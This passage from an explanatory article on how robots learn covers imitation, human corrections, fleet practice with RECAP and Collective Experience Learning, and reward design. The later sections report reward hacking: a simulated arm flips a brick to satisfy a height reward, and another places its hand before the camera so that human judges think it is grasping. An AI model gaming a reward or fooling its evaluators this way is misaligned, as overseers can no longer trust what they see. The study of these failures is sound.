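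The most common misleading cue is the robot's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. For example, a driver might press the brake once and release it once during a one-minute drive recorded ten times a second. A policy that repeats the previous action would match the driver on 598 of the 600 recorded steps, but it would never brake when driving on its own.

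de Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not seen, and then played worse. They also cite an experiment by other researchers with a realistic driving game. The network that received the car's recent path predicted human driving better than the one that did not, but it needed 2.9 interventions on average instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. (The collision counts varied a lot.) An engineer who adds a useful-looking sensor reading can therefore make a robot worse while every number on the training screen improves.

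The brake-light fault is hard to classify under the rough test for programming errors, because engineers could fix it either by masking the dashboard, which is a change of settings, or by collecting recordings in which the light and the braking do not occur together.

DAgger provides such recordings. When the learned policy fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels that moment with "brake" while the light is off, and the false rule stops fitting the data. De Haan and colleagues look for the right cues more directly, by training one network that works with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then ask an expert about the situations in which the versions' actions differ most or, if no expert is available, run the versions and compare their scores. Asking the expert this way required far fewer answers than DAgger, though the tests used fairly simple simulated tasks. *GABRIL*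 (2025) records where the demonstrator looks and trains the policy to attend to the same places.

A related fault affects the large models that now run many robots. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, set up scenes with several objects within reach and changed only which object the instruction named. On real robots, π0.5 completed the task with the object from the original instruction in 74.2% of trials and with the newly named one in 5.8%. For GR00T N1.7, another vision-language-action model, the figures were 90.8% and 3.3%.

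Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of simulated tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%, so the models were not simply ignoring the words. Jiang and colleagues could also identify the newly requested object from the network's internal values with high accuracy, but that information rarely determined which object the arm went for. This is probably because many training datasets pair each scene with one task, which lets a policy choose the right action from the scene alone. An ordinary success rate does not reveal the fault because the test uses the same pairs of scene and instruction.

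### Letting a person take over

In DAgger, the expert labels actions while the policy has control, which is awkward for a person. Someone holding a steering wheel that does not steer the car cannot feel the effect of each turn, reacts late, and then turns too far. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that labeling this way lowers the quality of the labels and can be dangerous.

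In HG-DAgger, a person watches and takes full control when something starts to go wrong, steers back to safety, and then hands control back. "HG" stands for "human-gated", because the person decides when control changes hands. Only the stretches under human control become new training data. In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger worked better than DAgger or plain cloning.

A robot can also learn from the periods when its supervisor doesn't intervene. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats these periods as a sign that the robot was doing well enough. If a supervisor watches our packing robot for ten minutes and takes over six times for five seconds each, then at ten recordings a second there are 300 recordings of human control and 5,700 of the robot working on its own. HG-DAgger learns from the 300, while the paper's method, Expert Intervention Learning,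 uses all 6,000.

The method learns a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given moment on. The function must place moments without an intervention on the acceptable side of a threshold and moments just before a takeover on the unacceptable side. The person's actions during the takeover show the robot how to recover. In a driving task on a real and a simulated car, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of human control, or about one minute.

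The method's weakness is that it treats a lack of intervention as approval. If a supervisor glances at a phone for ten seconds, everything the robot did in that time counts as approved in the training data. The method also aims only for "good enough" behavior. Spencer and colleagues openly accept this limit because learning the best action in every situation would require an expert's answer in every situation.

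### Going back before going on

When people take over, they naturally try to finish the job from wherever the robot has got to. RaC has them follow two rules instead. The first is to return the robot to a position the policy knows well before continuing the task. If the robot has wedged the phone at an angle against the edge of the box, for example, the operator lifts it back above the box and then inserts it. The second is to end the recording once the phone is in, because anything after that would show situations that the person and the policy had produced together.

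Hu and colleagues argue that clean recordings lack recovery behaviour such as lifting the phone clear, which undoes progress. They found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. Recovery should also be easier to learn than insertion, because the robot can lift the phone to many positions above the box but can fit it into the box in only one.

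A robot that can recover from a failed attempt can try again. If each insertion works 60% of the time and the robot always recovers from a failure, the chance of success within three tries is $1-0.4^3$, or about 94%. If it recovers only half the time, the chance is about 74%. Both figures are correct only if each try is independent of the others. A robot that misjudges where the phone lies will probably misjudge it again, so three tries will succeed little more often than one.

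Hu and colleagues tested RaC on real robots that hung a shirt, sealed an airtight lid and packed a takeaway box, and on a simulated assembly task. They report that it did better than the best earlier method with a tenth of the data-collection time, and that success rose with the number of recoveries the robot made. The training objective was still ordinary imitation, so the gain came from the choice of recordings. The study of 96 robots also found that corrections helped.

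### Correcting a robot in words

A human takeover shows the robot what to do at one moment, but not why. If someone steers a cup of coffee away from a laptop, the robot could learn to avoid the laptop, all electronics, or that corner of the table. A one-sentence explanation from the person can resolve the ambiguity.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, present a system called FLEX, from MIT and New York University, that uses typed corrections in this way. The robot in their system plans its movements to get the highest reward, and the reward is a weighted sum of features:

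$$R(\tau)=\theta^{\top}\Phi(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a planned movement, $\Phi$ lists measurable features such as the distance to the laptop, and $\theta$ holds each feature's weight. Demonstrations cannot give weight to a feature that is missing from the list, such as the charging cable in the earlier example. FLEX therefore uses sentences to change the list and demonstrations to set the weights.

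When a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model checks whether the list of features already covers the complaint. If not, it adds a feature for the distance to the laptop and writes code to calculate it. It then infers the intention behind the complaint and may widen the feature to cover all electronics. Finally, it removes features that no longer matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

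In seven small navigation problems on a grid, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99, with the lowest on the simplest problem. In longer sequences with a simulated arm, FLEX usually needed one or two corrections to learn the preference and kept it when the objects changed.

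Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX above the add-only system for performance and for understanding what they meant, but the differences in ease of use were not statistically significant. The participants watched a simulated arm because some of the rival systems moved erratically, and the researchers told them which preference to teach. Lee and colleagues later used the same sentences with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward. Nobody has yet shown a person using FLEX to correct a physical robot while the robot is working.

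When a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop," FLEX ignores the part about how much weight to give that distance. It also has trouble with unusual preferences, because its language model relies on common sense to guess what the user means.

FLEX is designed to avoid the fault that Jiang and colleagues found. A correction changes the reward that the robot uses to plan, so the words cannot go unused inside a network. However, the language model may turn each correction into new program code. A mistake in that code is an ordinary programming error, and the person who typed the correction is poorly equipped to find it.

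### What corrections cost

The original form of DAgger requires the most human attention. One 50-second attempt at ten decisions a second needs 500 labels, so ten rounds of ten attempts need 50,000. Spencer and colleagues describe this work as mentally demanding, and much of it is redundant. Letting the robot decide when to ask for labels reduces their number, but people find sudden requests for a single action harder to handle than steering continuously for a while.

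With human-gated takeover, the person steers only when necessary but has to watch all the time. The "one minute" of human control in Spencer and colleagues' driving task does not include the time spent watching. Corrections also take longer to collect as the robot improves. If the packing robot slips in one attempt out of ten, a supervisor sees a slip about every eight minutes. If it slips in one out of a thousand, the supervisor has to watch and stay alert for nearly 14 hours to record one correction.

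## How does a robot learn from its own mistakes?

If a robot can learn from its own attempts, nobody has to watch it work correctly for 14 hours to record one correction. But a failed attempt contains less information than a correction. When the packing robot drops a phone, the recording shows what not to do, whereas a person who takes over also shows what to do instead.

Behaviour cloning can't use a recording of a robot's own failed attempts. Simply adding the robot's attempts to the training data would teach it to keep making the same mistakes, as Physical Intelligence explains in π*0.6 (2025), its announcement of a method for learning from practice.

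A robot trained to copy only its successful attempts may learn a clumsy grasp from one of them, and it may miss nine good steps in an attempt that failed on the tenth. A phone-packing attempt in the 96-robot study has about 3,500 recorded time steps but gets a single verdict at the end. That makes it hard to work out which actions caused the result, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't fit the portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee) into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle earlier.

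### Estimating how an attempt is going

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, the full paper on the same work, solve credit assignment with a value function. They call their method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure, and a program turns the mark into a reward for every time step:

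$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

This closely resembles the scoring rule for the phone task in *ALOE* and has the same weakness, because people choose $C_{\text{fail}}$ and can set it too low.

The value function $V(o)$ estimates the total reward from observation $o$ to the end of the attempt. In an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps still to go. To train it, a program takes each recorded moment, calculates how the attempt went from then on, and adjusts a separate neural network to predict that result from the camera images and the instruction. The network gives a probability for each of 201 ranges of outcome, and the average is the value. Suppose that half of all attempts with a jammed phone succeed about 100 steps later and the other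 half fail, with a penalty of 2,000. Ignoring the steps before the failure, the value of a jammed phone is about −1,050. (Amin and colleagues rescale all values to lie between −1 and 0, because some tasks take much longer than others.)

The advantage compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Say the value function expects the packing robot to need 300 more steps. Fifty steps later, it expects 280 more. The robot has lost 50 points for the time, the new value is −280 and the old one was −300, so the advantage is

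$$-50-280+300=-30.$$

The robot used 50 steps to get 20 steps closer to the end, so whatever it did was a mistake that wasted 30 steps, giving an advantage of −30. If 250 steps had remained instead of 280, the advantage would have been zero, and if 230 had remained, it would have been +20.

The same calculation can trace a failed insertion to a bad grasp. If earlier attempts with the phone held at a slant usually ended in a long struggle at the box, the value drops as soon as the robot picks up a phone that way, so the grasp gets a negative advantage. The struggle itself may get an advantage near zero, because the earlier drop in value already accounted for it. This works only if the slant is visible to the cameras and appears often enough in the recordings.

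Amin and colleagues plot the estimates for two real attempts. In a successful laundry attempt, the left arm swings up and crumples a folded shirt before the robot recovers, and the value function registers the crumpling as a setback. In a failed attempt to take a water filter out of a refrigerator, the robot opens the door but then tips the filter over. Labeling each whole attempt a success or a failure would have made crumpling the shirt a good example and opening the door a bad one.

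### From estimates to a better policy

RECAP passes these judgements to the policy as text. During training, the input for each recorded action includes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the place where the policy produces its movement. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with much the same imitation loss as before, so it learns what good and bad actions look like in each situation. When the robot is in use, the input always contains "Advantage: positive".

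A small invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the packing robot grips the phone by its long edges in 40% of attempts and by a corner in the other 60%. The value function gives a positive label to 90% of the edge grips and 20% of the corner grips. Among the positive examples, the share of edge grips is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.2}=75\%.$$

A policy that has learned the labels accurately will therefore use the edge grip 75% of the time when given the positive label, compared with 40% in the recordings it imitated. Engineers can exaggerate this effect, for example by squaring the 0.9 and the 0.2 in the formula, which raises the share to 93%. Amin and colleagues mostly avoid this because strong exaggeration can push the movements to extremes.

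If the advantages are right, the new policy is in theory at least as good as the one that collected the data. But the calculation only changes how often the robot does things it already does. If the robot never tries the edge grip, there is no recording of it to label as positive. RECAP doesn't deliberately search for new movements. It relies on randomness in the policy and on people who take over control of the robot.

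Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since operators don't always act well and a takeover disrupts the robot's work. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. Other actions get the positive label if they score above a threshold, which the team set for each task from the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions. An action can therefore fall slightly short of expectations and still count as positive. They chose this percentile because it worked, without systematically testing others.

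Both networks first learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. The policy then trains on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive. The robot then practises, people mark the attempts, and the engineers retrain the value function and then the policy on everything collected for the task so far. Each round of retraining starts from the broadly trained networks, because continuing from the latest version let the behaviour drift over several rounds. An average round takes about 200 hours on one H100, a processor for training large models.

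Reinforcement learning more often adjusts the policy directly, by making each action more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. This is difficult for policies that build a movement out of noise, because the probability they give to a particular movement is hard to calculate. But *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to diffusion policies on real robots. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and with a method that gives more weight to actions with a high advantage. They trained both alternatives on the data that RECAP had collected for folding T-shirts and shorts. RECAP completed far more folds per hour than either, and neither clearly improved on the policy trained from demonstrations. The team had to limit PPO to very small policy changes to keep it stable.

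### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The tests used a fixed robot with two arms and simple grippers. It made double espressos, folded laundry, and built and labelled cardboard boxes for a factory. Each job had a time limit, such as 200 seconds for an espresso. Spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter also counted as a failure.

On espresso and the harder laundry task, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the harder laundry task. *π*0.6* (2025), the first version of the paper, reports that the robot trained on 11 types of clothing for that task but was scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest types.

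For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without human corrections. Two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of successful folds per hour by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, so the second mainly made the robot faster. A policy trained to copy people tends to work at the pace of those who steered the arms, whereas RECAP's reward subtracts a point for every step, which favours quicker movements. For box assembly, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with a person ready to intervene. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, but recovered after the second, which doubled the rate.

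The robots also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and made espresso for 13 hours, according to the paper. The company announced that the robot made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. The success rates come from tests in the settings where the robots had practised, so they measure how well a robot can master one workplace, not how it would do in another.

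In another test, the team tried to stop the policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, which it often did when the shirt lay flat on the table in a certain way. The team started every attempt from that position and counted it as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or extra demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

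A person only had to notice the collar problem and make the definition of success stricter, without writing any code about collars. By the rough test for programming errors, this was a learned fault, and the robot corrected it through practice. This took 1,200 attempts, or up to 67 hours of robot time at the limit of 200 seconds each, for one orange T-shirt in one starting position. If a programmer had written the folding routine by hand, changing it to turn the shirt over might have taken an afternoon.

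### Looking up a success that matches the failure

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes Collective Experience Learning, in which many robots share one policy and pool their attempts. If one robot fails at something, another has probably managed it. The training program uses the failure to decide which successes to look for, and the recordings of those successes show what to do. The method uses no value function and never trains on a failed action.

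Operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and successes go into a shared store. When an attempt fails, the program takes a clip of up to three seconds that stops a third of a second before the end, because the last frames may show only the aftermath. It searches every stored success for the stretch that looks most like the clip, comparing both camera images and joint positions. The order of events has to match, but the successful robot may have moved at up to half the speed. The program keeps the ten best matches and adds a second of recording before and after each.

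These stretches then appear more often in training. Each short run of actions in the store has a weight $w$, and the chance that training uses it is proportional to that weight. After each search the program updates the weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}=0.88\,w_{\text{old}}+(\text{share of the run inside a matched stretch})$$

A newly recorded run starts with a weight of 0.5. If a search matches the whole run, the run's weight rises to $0.88\times0.5+1=1.44$, while an unmatched run's weight falls to 0.44, so training uses the matched run about three times as often. The weight of a run that matches every failure approaches 8.3. If the robots stop failing at that point in the task, the run's weight halves after five or six more searches, and training shifts to other problems.

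In one phone-packing failure, the left arm kept adjusting the angle of the lid until the lid toppled over. A search of recordings found three in which a robot had put the lid on correctly. The policy was then trained on those movements with ordinary imitation learning.

The study explains the benefit with a simplified model in which a task has separate stages and the robot must complete all of them. If $\phi_k$ is the chance of failing at stage $k$, the chance of overall success is

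$$J=\prod_k(1-\phi_k),$$

and the gain from training a little on one successful example of stage $k$ is proportional to $J\phi_k^2$. One factor of $\phi_k$ appears because a policy that rarely fails at a stage has little left to learn from another example of it. The other appears because small changes at such a stage barely affect the overall result. If the robot fails 15% of the time at the lid and 1% of the time at the manual, an example of closing the lid is therefore worth 225 times as much as an example of placing the manual. Copying all successes equally would spend as much training on one as on the other.

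The search can also retrieve the wrong examples, because the clip covers only the last few seconds. If the lid topples because the robot put the charging adapter in crooked a minute earlier, the program will probably retrieve good lid placements when the robot needs practice with adapters. RECAP's value function could in principle register the adapter mistake when it happens.

### What the fleet learned

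The robots learned five tasks in three stages. They first trained on demonstrations, then on human corrections, and finally on their own practice, without further demonstrations or corrections. The testers used two robots that had contributed no training data and ran 120 trials of each policy on each task. The last column of the table shows the results for six people who steered the same kind of robot remotely.

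| Task | After demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet practice | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | 80.7% |

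After practice, the robots beat the average operator on every task. The comparison slightly favors the robots, because people are much clumsier when steering a robot from a distance than when using their own hands, and the operators' results varied widely. In phone packing, the worst operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts, and the best two each succeeded in 19. Two operators assembled the stool in all 20 attempts, while the trained policy failed in 8 of its 120 trials. Twenty attempts are too few to rank individuals, but the policy seems to have matched good operators more than surpassed them.

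Practice can make a robot worse. The policy started with a 79.2% success rate at packing phones, and practice with the search raised it to 86.7%. When the team switched off the search and had 16 robots copy all their successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2%.

Other settings also made a large difference, and one mattered more than the search itself. Leaving out the extra second before and after each matched stretch gave 57.5%. Sending the updated policy to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%, and letting the weights fade faster, with a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.88, gave 70.8%. Of the six altered versions the team tested, four ended below the starting policy. An engineer who chose one of these values would get no error message, but the robot would pack phones less well after a day of practice than before.

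The number of robots mattered too. On all five tasks, the smallest fleet the team tried ended up with a worse policy than it started with. For flowers and clothes, the drop was two or three trials in 120, which could be chance. But the success rate fell from 60.0% to 40.0% when two robots practised phone charging, and from 79.2% to 50.8% when four practised phone packing. Phone packing reached 70.8% with eight robots, 86.7% with 16 and 98.3% with 96. The study suggests that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match its failures.

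Each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Four robots that practised for 24 times as long might do as well as 96, or they might adapt to the quirks of those four machines. The correction stage gives some reason to expect the second outcome. When the team collected corrections on only one robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, perhaps because the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

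The same study reports that its method beat RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points, but this is weak evidence about which is better because the team tested a simplified version of RECAP. That version had one round of practice, a separate small value function for each task, and no earlier training with advantage labels. For phone packing, it had 458 new attempts to learn from, along with data from the correction stage, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a single day.

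### Practice on one robot

Few workshops own 96 robots, but engineers can reduce the practice a robot needs by leaving the large policy unchanged and training a small network to adjust its movements. This is called residual learning. If the large policy would move the gripper to a point 2 mm left of the phone box, the small network only has to learn to shift the movement 2 mm to the right.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* adapted a technique called RLT to test another version of this to compare with its own method. The adjustments start at zero, so at first the robot behaves exactly as it did before. A strict limit keeps each adjustment small, and the small network does not adjust the grippers. A second network estimates the value of each adjusted movement from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else.

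After about 70 attempts on one robot, success at phone charging rose from 60.0% to 75.8%. Success at phone packing rose from 79.2% to 85.0% after about 40 attempts, whereas the fleet method, using four robots, had made the policy much worse by that stage. About 100 attempts at the stool task brought no improvement. Human corrections made up 20% to 80% of the practice data, depending on the task.

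Residual learning is safe to start because it can make only small adjustments, but this also restricts what it can fix. An adjustment of a few millimetres can line up a plug with a socket, but it can't turn a shirt the right way up. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) use residual learning as an intermediate step in a method called PLD. They train the small network, use it to generate new data, and then train the large model on that data so that the large model itself improves.

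### Thirty faults in a day of practice

The study of 96 robots includes a log of equipment faults that interrupted the robots during one day of phone packing, from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break for lunch. The log lists 30 faults on 22 robots and leaves out failed attempts at the task. Nineteen faults began in the computers or the network, for example when a computer ran out of memory or lost its connection. Nine began in the robots' hardware, such as a joint, a battery or a sensor, and in the other two cases the robot wasn't ready to start. The computing and network faults lasted a median of 15 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for the hardware faults, although one hardware fault lasted 72 minutes.

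Policy training could not have prevented any of these faults. The log doesn't show how many were programming errors, because a computer can run out of memory through a bug or because it has too little. But nearly two thirds of the interruptions came from ordinary computing problems outside the learned policy.

Learning in a fleet also requires more of this surrounding software. The 96 robots sent their camera images to servers in a data centre, which ran the policy and returned the movements. If the program controlling one robot crashed while waiting for a reply, its replacement could receive that reply instead. The robot would then carry out a movement meant for a situation that no longer existed, and the training data would pair that movement with the wrong images. Neither mistake would produce an error message. The engineers prevented this by giving every program its own identity and rejecting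 any reply addressed to a predecessor, a precaution that a hand-programmed robot working alone would not have needed.

The precautions seem to have worked. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as in the ten minutes before it. The fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to faults. Four robots did not return to work that day after their shared computer ran out of memory at 17:17.

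### What people still supply

In both methods people provide the starting demonstrations, and in both they corrected the robots before or during practice. They also judge whether each attempt succeeded. The 96 robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators had to judge one every two and a half seconds on average. After each attempt someone had to take the phone, cable and manual out of the box and put them back in place. Neither judging nor resetting requires the skill of steering two robot arms, so the fleet could grow without more expert operators, but the amount of this work grows with the number of robots. Amin and colleagues list the same dependence on human labels, corrections and resets first among RECAP's limitations.

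Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, holds that learning comes from trial and error, not imitation. The last stage of the fleet study supports his view. Corrections had reduced the average failure rate from 63.7% to 19.0%, about a third of its earlier level. Practice then reduced it to 2.7%, about a seventh of that, without new human movements to copy. RECAP also made robots faster than they were after demonstrations, and its T-shirt results came from practice without corrections.

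In percentage points, however, corrections helped more than practice. They added 44.7 points to the average success rate, while practice added 16.3. Practice also depended on the earlier stages. After demonstrations alone, the phone-packing policy succeeded in 2 of 120 trials. At that rate, the 9,834 attempts that the 96 robots made in one day would have produced about 160 successes to learn from. A policy that began with random movements would almost certainly have produced none, because it would have had to complete ten steps in the right order by accident.

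The two kinds of learning are also harder to separate than Sutton's claim suggests. Collective Experience Learning improves the policy by imitating the robots' own attempts, using the same kind of loss as behaviour cloning. RECAP's policy also learns by imitation, with a label that says how good each action was. In both, trial and error supplies the examples and shows how good they were, and the policy learns from them by imitation. Both experiments started with demonstrations, so neither can show whether a robot could learn without them given enough time. For a factory that wants robots boxing phones this year, starting from demonstrations is clearly cheaper.

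## How does a robot know that it has made a mistake?

A robot that practises receives a score for each attempt, and training corrects only what lowers that score. RECAP's T-shirt policy stopped folding shirts with the collar underneath only after people began to count those folds as failures. If the score is wrong, the robot has a programming error that practice will not remove, because practice makes the robot better at whatever the score rewards.

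### How large must the penalty for failure be?

Like *ALOE*'s scoring rule for the phone task, RECAP's rule can score a failure higher than a success if the penalty for failure, $C$, is too small. According to *π*0.6*, RECAP's engineers choose $C$ so that failed attempts score low. However, how large $C$ has to be depends on how long the task takes. If $C=500$ and each step subtracts one point, packing the phone in 600 steps scores −600, while dropping it after 50 steps scores −550.

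The value function passes this error on to the policy. Fifty steps into a slow but sound attempt, it predicts 550 more steps, so the value is −550. Dropping the phone ends the attempt with a penalty of 500, so the drop has an advantage of $-500+550=+50$. The training program would label the drop as a good action, and the next policy would drop phones more often.

A penalty above the step limit, which is 2,000 in the phone task, puts every failure below every success. But this compares only finished attempts, and a robot in the middle of one may still fail. Suppose that carrying on takes $S$ more steps and then succeeds with probability $p$. The average score for carrying on is $-S-(1-p)C$, and the score for dropping the phone at once is $-C$. Carrying on is better only if

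$$-S-(1-p)C>-C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C>\frac{S}{p}.$$

For $S=600$, the penalty has to exceed 667 if the robot succeeds 90% of the time, and 6,000 if it succeeds 10% of the time. With a smaller penalty, the robot gets its best score by failing quickly. The phone-packing policy in the fleet study succeeded in 2 of 120 trials after demonstrations alone, so it would need a penalty of more than 36,000.

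A huge penalty also has a drawback, because $C$ determines how much time the robot should spend to avoid a risk. Cutting the chance of failure by one percentage point is worth 20 extra steps when $C$ is 2,000 but 360 when it is 36,000, so a robot that is already reliable would move very slowly. A cleaner fix is to give every failure the same total, such as −2,000, no matter when it happens. The robot then gains nothing from a quick drop, and it should carry on as long as it has any chance of finishing within the limit.

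Either repair changes one line of the scoring rule, so by the rough test this fault is a programming error. RECAP's own penalty was evidently large enough for its tasks, since practice reduced failures on them.

### The flipped brick and the hand in front of the camera

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their basic reward was one point for a finished stack and nothing otherwise. An arm that starts with random movements almost never finishes a stack in the 7.5 seconds allowed, so they also rewarded steps along the way.

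According to a widely repeated account of this project, one of those rewards measured the height of the brick's underside. The programmers expected the arm to lift the brick, but it turned the brick upside down on the table instead, which also raised the underside. The code worked as written. Researchers call it reward hacking when a robot gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

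One way to avoid writing a faulty reward is to let people judge the behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of short clips. A program looked for the reward that best explained the choices, and the robot then practised with that reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The team spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

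But people can judge only what they see. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing video clips had only a flat picture to judge from, so training reinforced the movements that looked right. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges estimate depth.

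Some newer systems have a large model write the reward. In *Reflection-Based Task Adaptation for Self-Improving VLA*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o videos of a simulated arm's failures and had it assemble a reward from ready-made parts. When the arm kept hitting a packet of cream cheese on its way to a coffee pot, the model added a reward for avoiding the cheese. When the arm then tilted the pot, the model added another for holding it level.

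The full method, which also trained the robot to imitate its own best successes, reached a 63.0% success rate on ten difficult tasks, compared with 52.6% without the model-written reward. When the imitation was removed, performance rose quickly and then collapsed to a final success rate of 0%. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking. This is plausible, because an arm can earn a reward for avoiding cheese by keeping away from the whole table, but the success rate doesn't show what the arm was actually doing.

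### People, written checks and reward models

People, a hand-written check, or a reward model can judge whether a robot has succeeded. In the RECAP tests, people assessed each attempt against criteria for its task, such as fold quality or damage to the box, and the team reduced the result to a yes or a no. A hand-written check works best in simulation, where a program has access to the exact position of every object and can test whether, say, a shoe is on a mat.

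A reward model is a neural network that scores a robot's attempt at a task, based on the instruction and a video of the attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models (networks that take both images and text) as reward models. The test set had 2,831 videos of real robots, each with a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). They measured error as the average distance between the model's score and the correct one.

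GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85, and the weakest model by 1.61. Lee and colleagues trained a model of their own, RoboReward 8B, which had the lowest error, at 0.67. Accuracy varied widely from robot to robot. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one group of videos and 1.49 on another. (The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.)

Training a reward model requires examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. One team turned recordings of successes into examples of failure by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot appeared to stop halfway. A smaller version of their model had an error of 0.85 when trained with these artificial failures and 1.45 when trained without them.

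They then had a real arm practise two tasks with rewards from different sources, and ran 20 trials of each resulting policy.

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.91 on the videos. A difference of about a quarter of a point in average error coincided with a large difference in what the robot learned, although 20 trials give only rough percentages.

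A judge also has to become more accurate as the robot improves. Suppose a judge, human or machine, gets 2% of its verdicts wrong. If the robot succeeds in 360 of 1,000 attempts, the judge reports about 634 failures, of which about 7 are actually successes. If the robot succeeds in 970 attempts, the judge reports about 49 failures, of which about 19 are actually successes. A robot that learns from those 49 reports spends much of its practice learning to avoid things it did well.

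The wording of an instruction is another source of error. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), as its title suggests, concerns reward models that score the same robot run differently when someone paraphrases the instruction.

### More right drawers and more wrong ones

A reward model can be accurate on average and still teach a robot something harmful. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a model called Robometer. Before practice, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed at the task and opened the upper drawer further instead. Practice with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success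 rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance.

Neither the success rate nor an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed that Robometer could barely distinguish a success from a failure in which the robot opened the upper drawer. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures in the test were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognise.

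The amount by which training changes each outcome follows roughly from a formula. If training raises the average reward but also keeps the policy close to its starting point, then

$$\text{new share}\ \propto\ \text{old share}\times e^{r/\beta},$$

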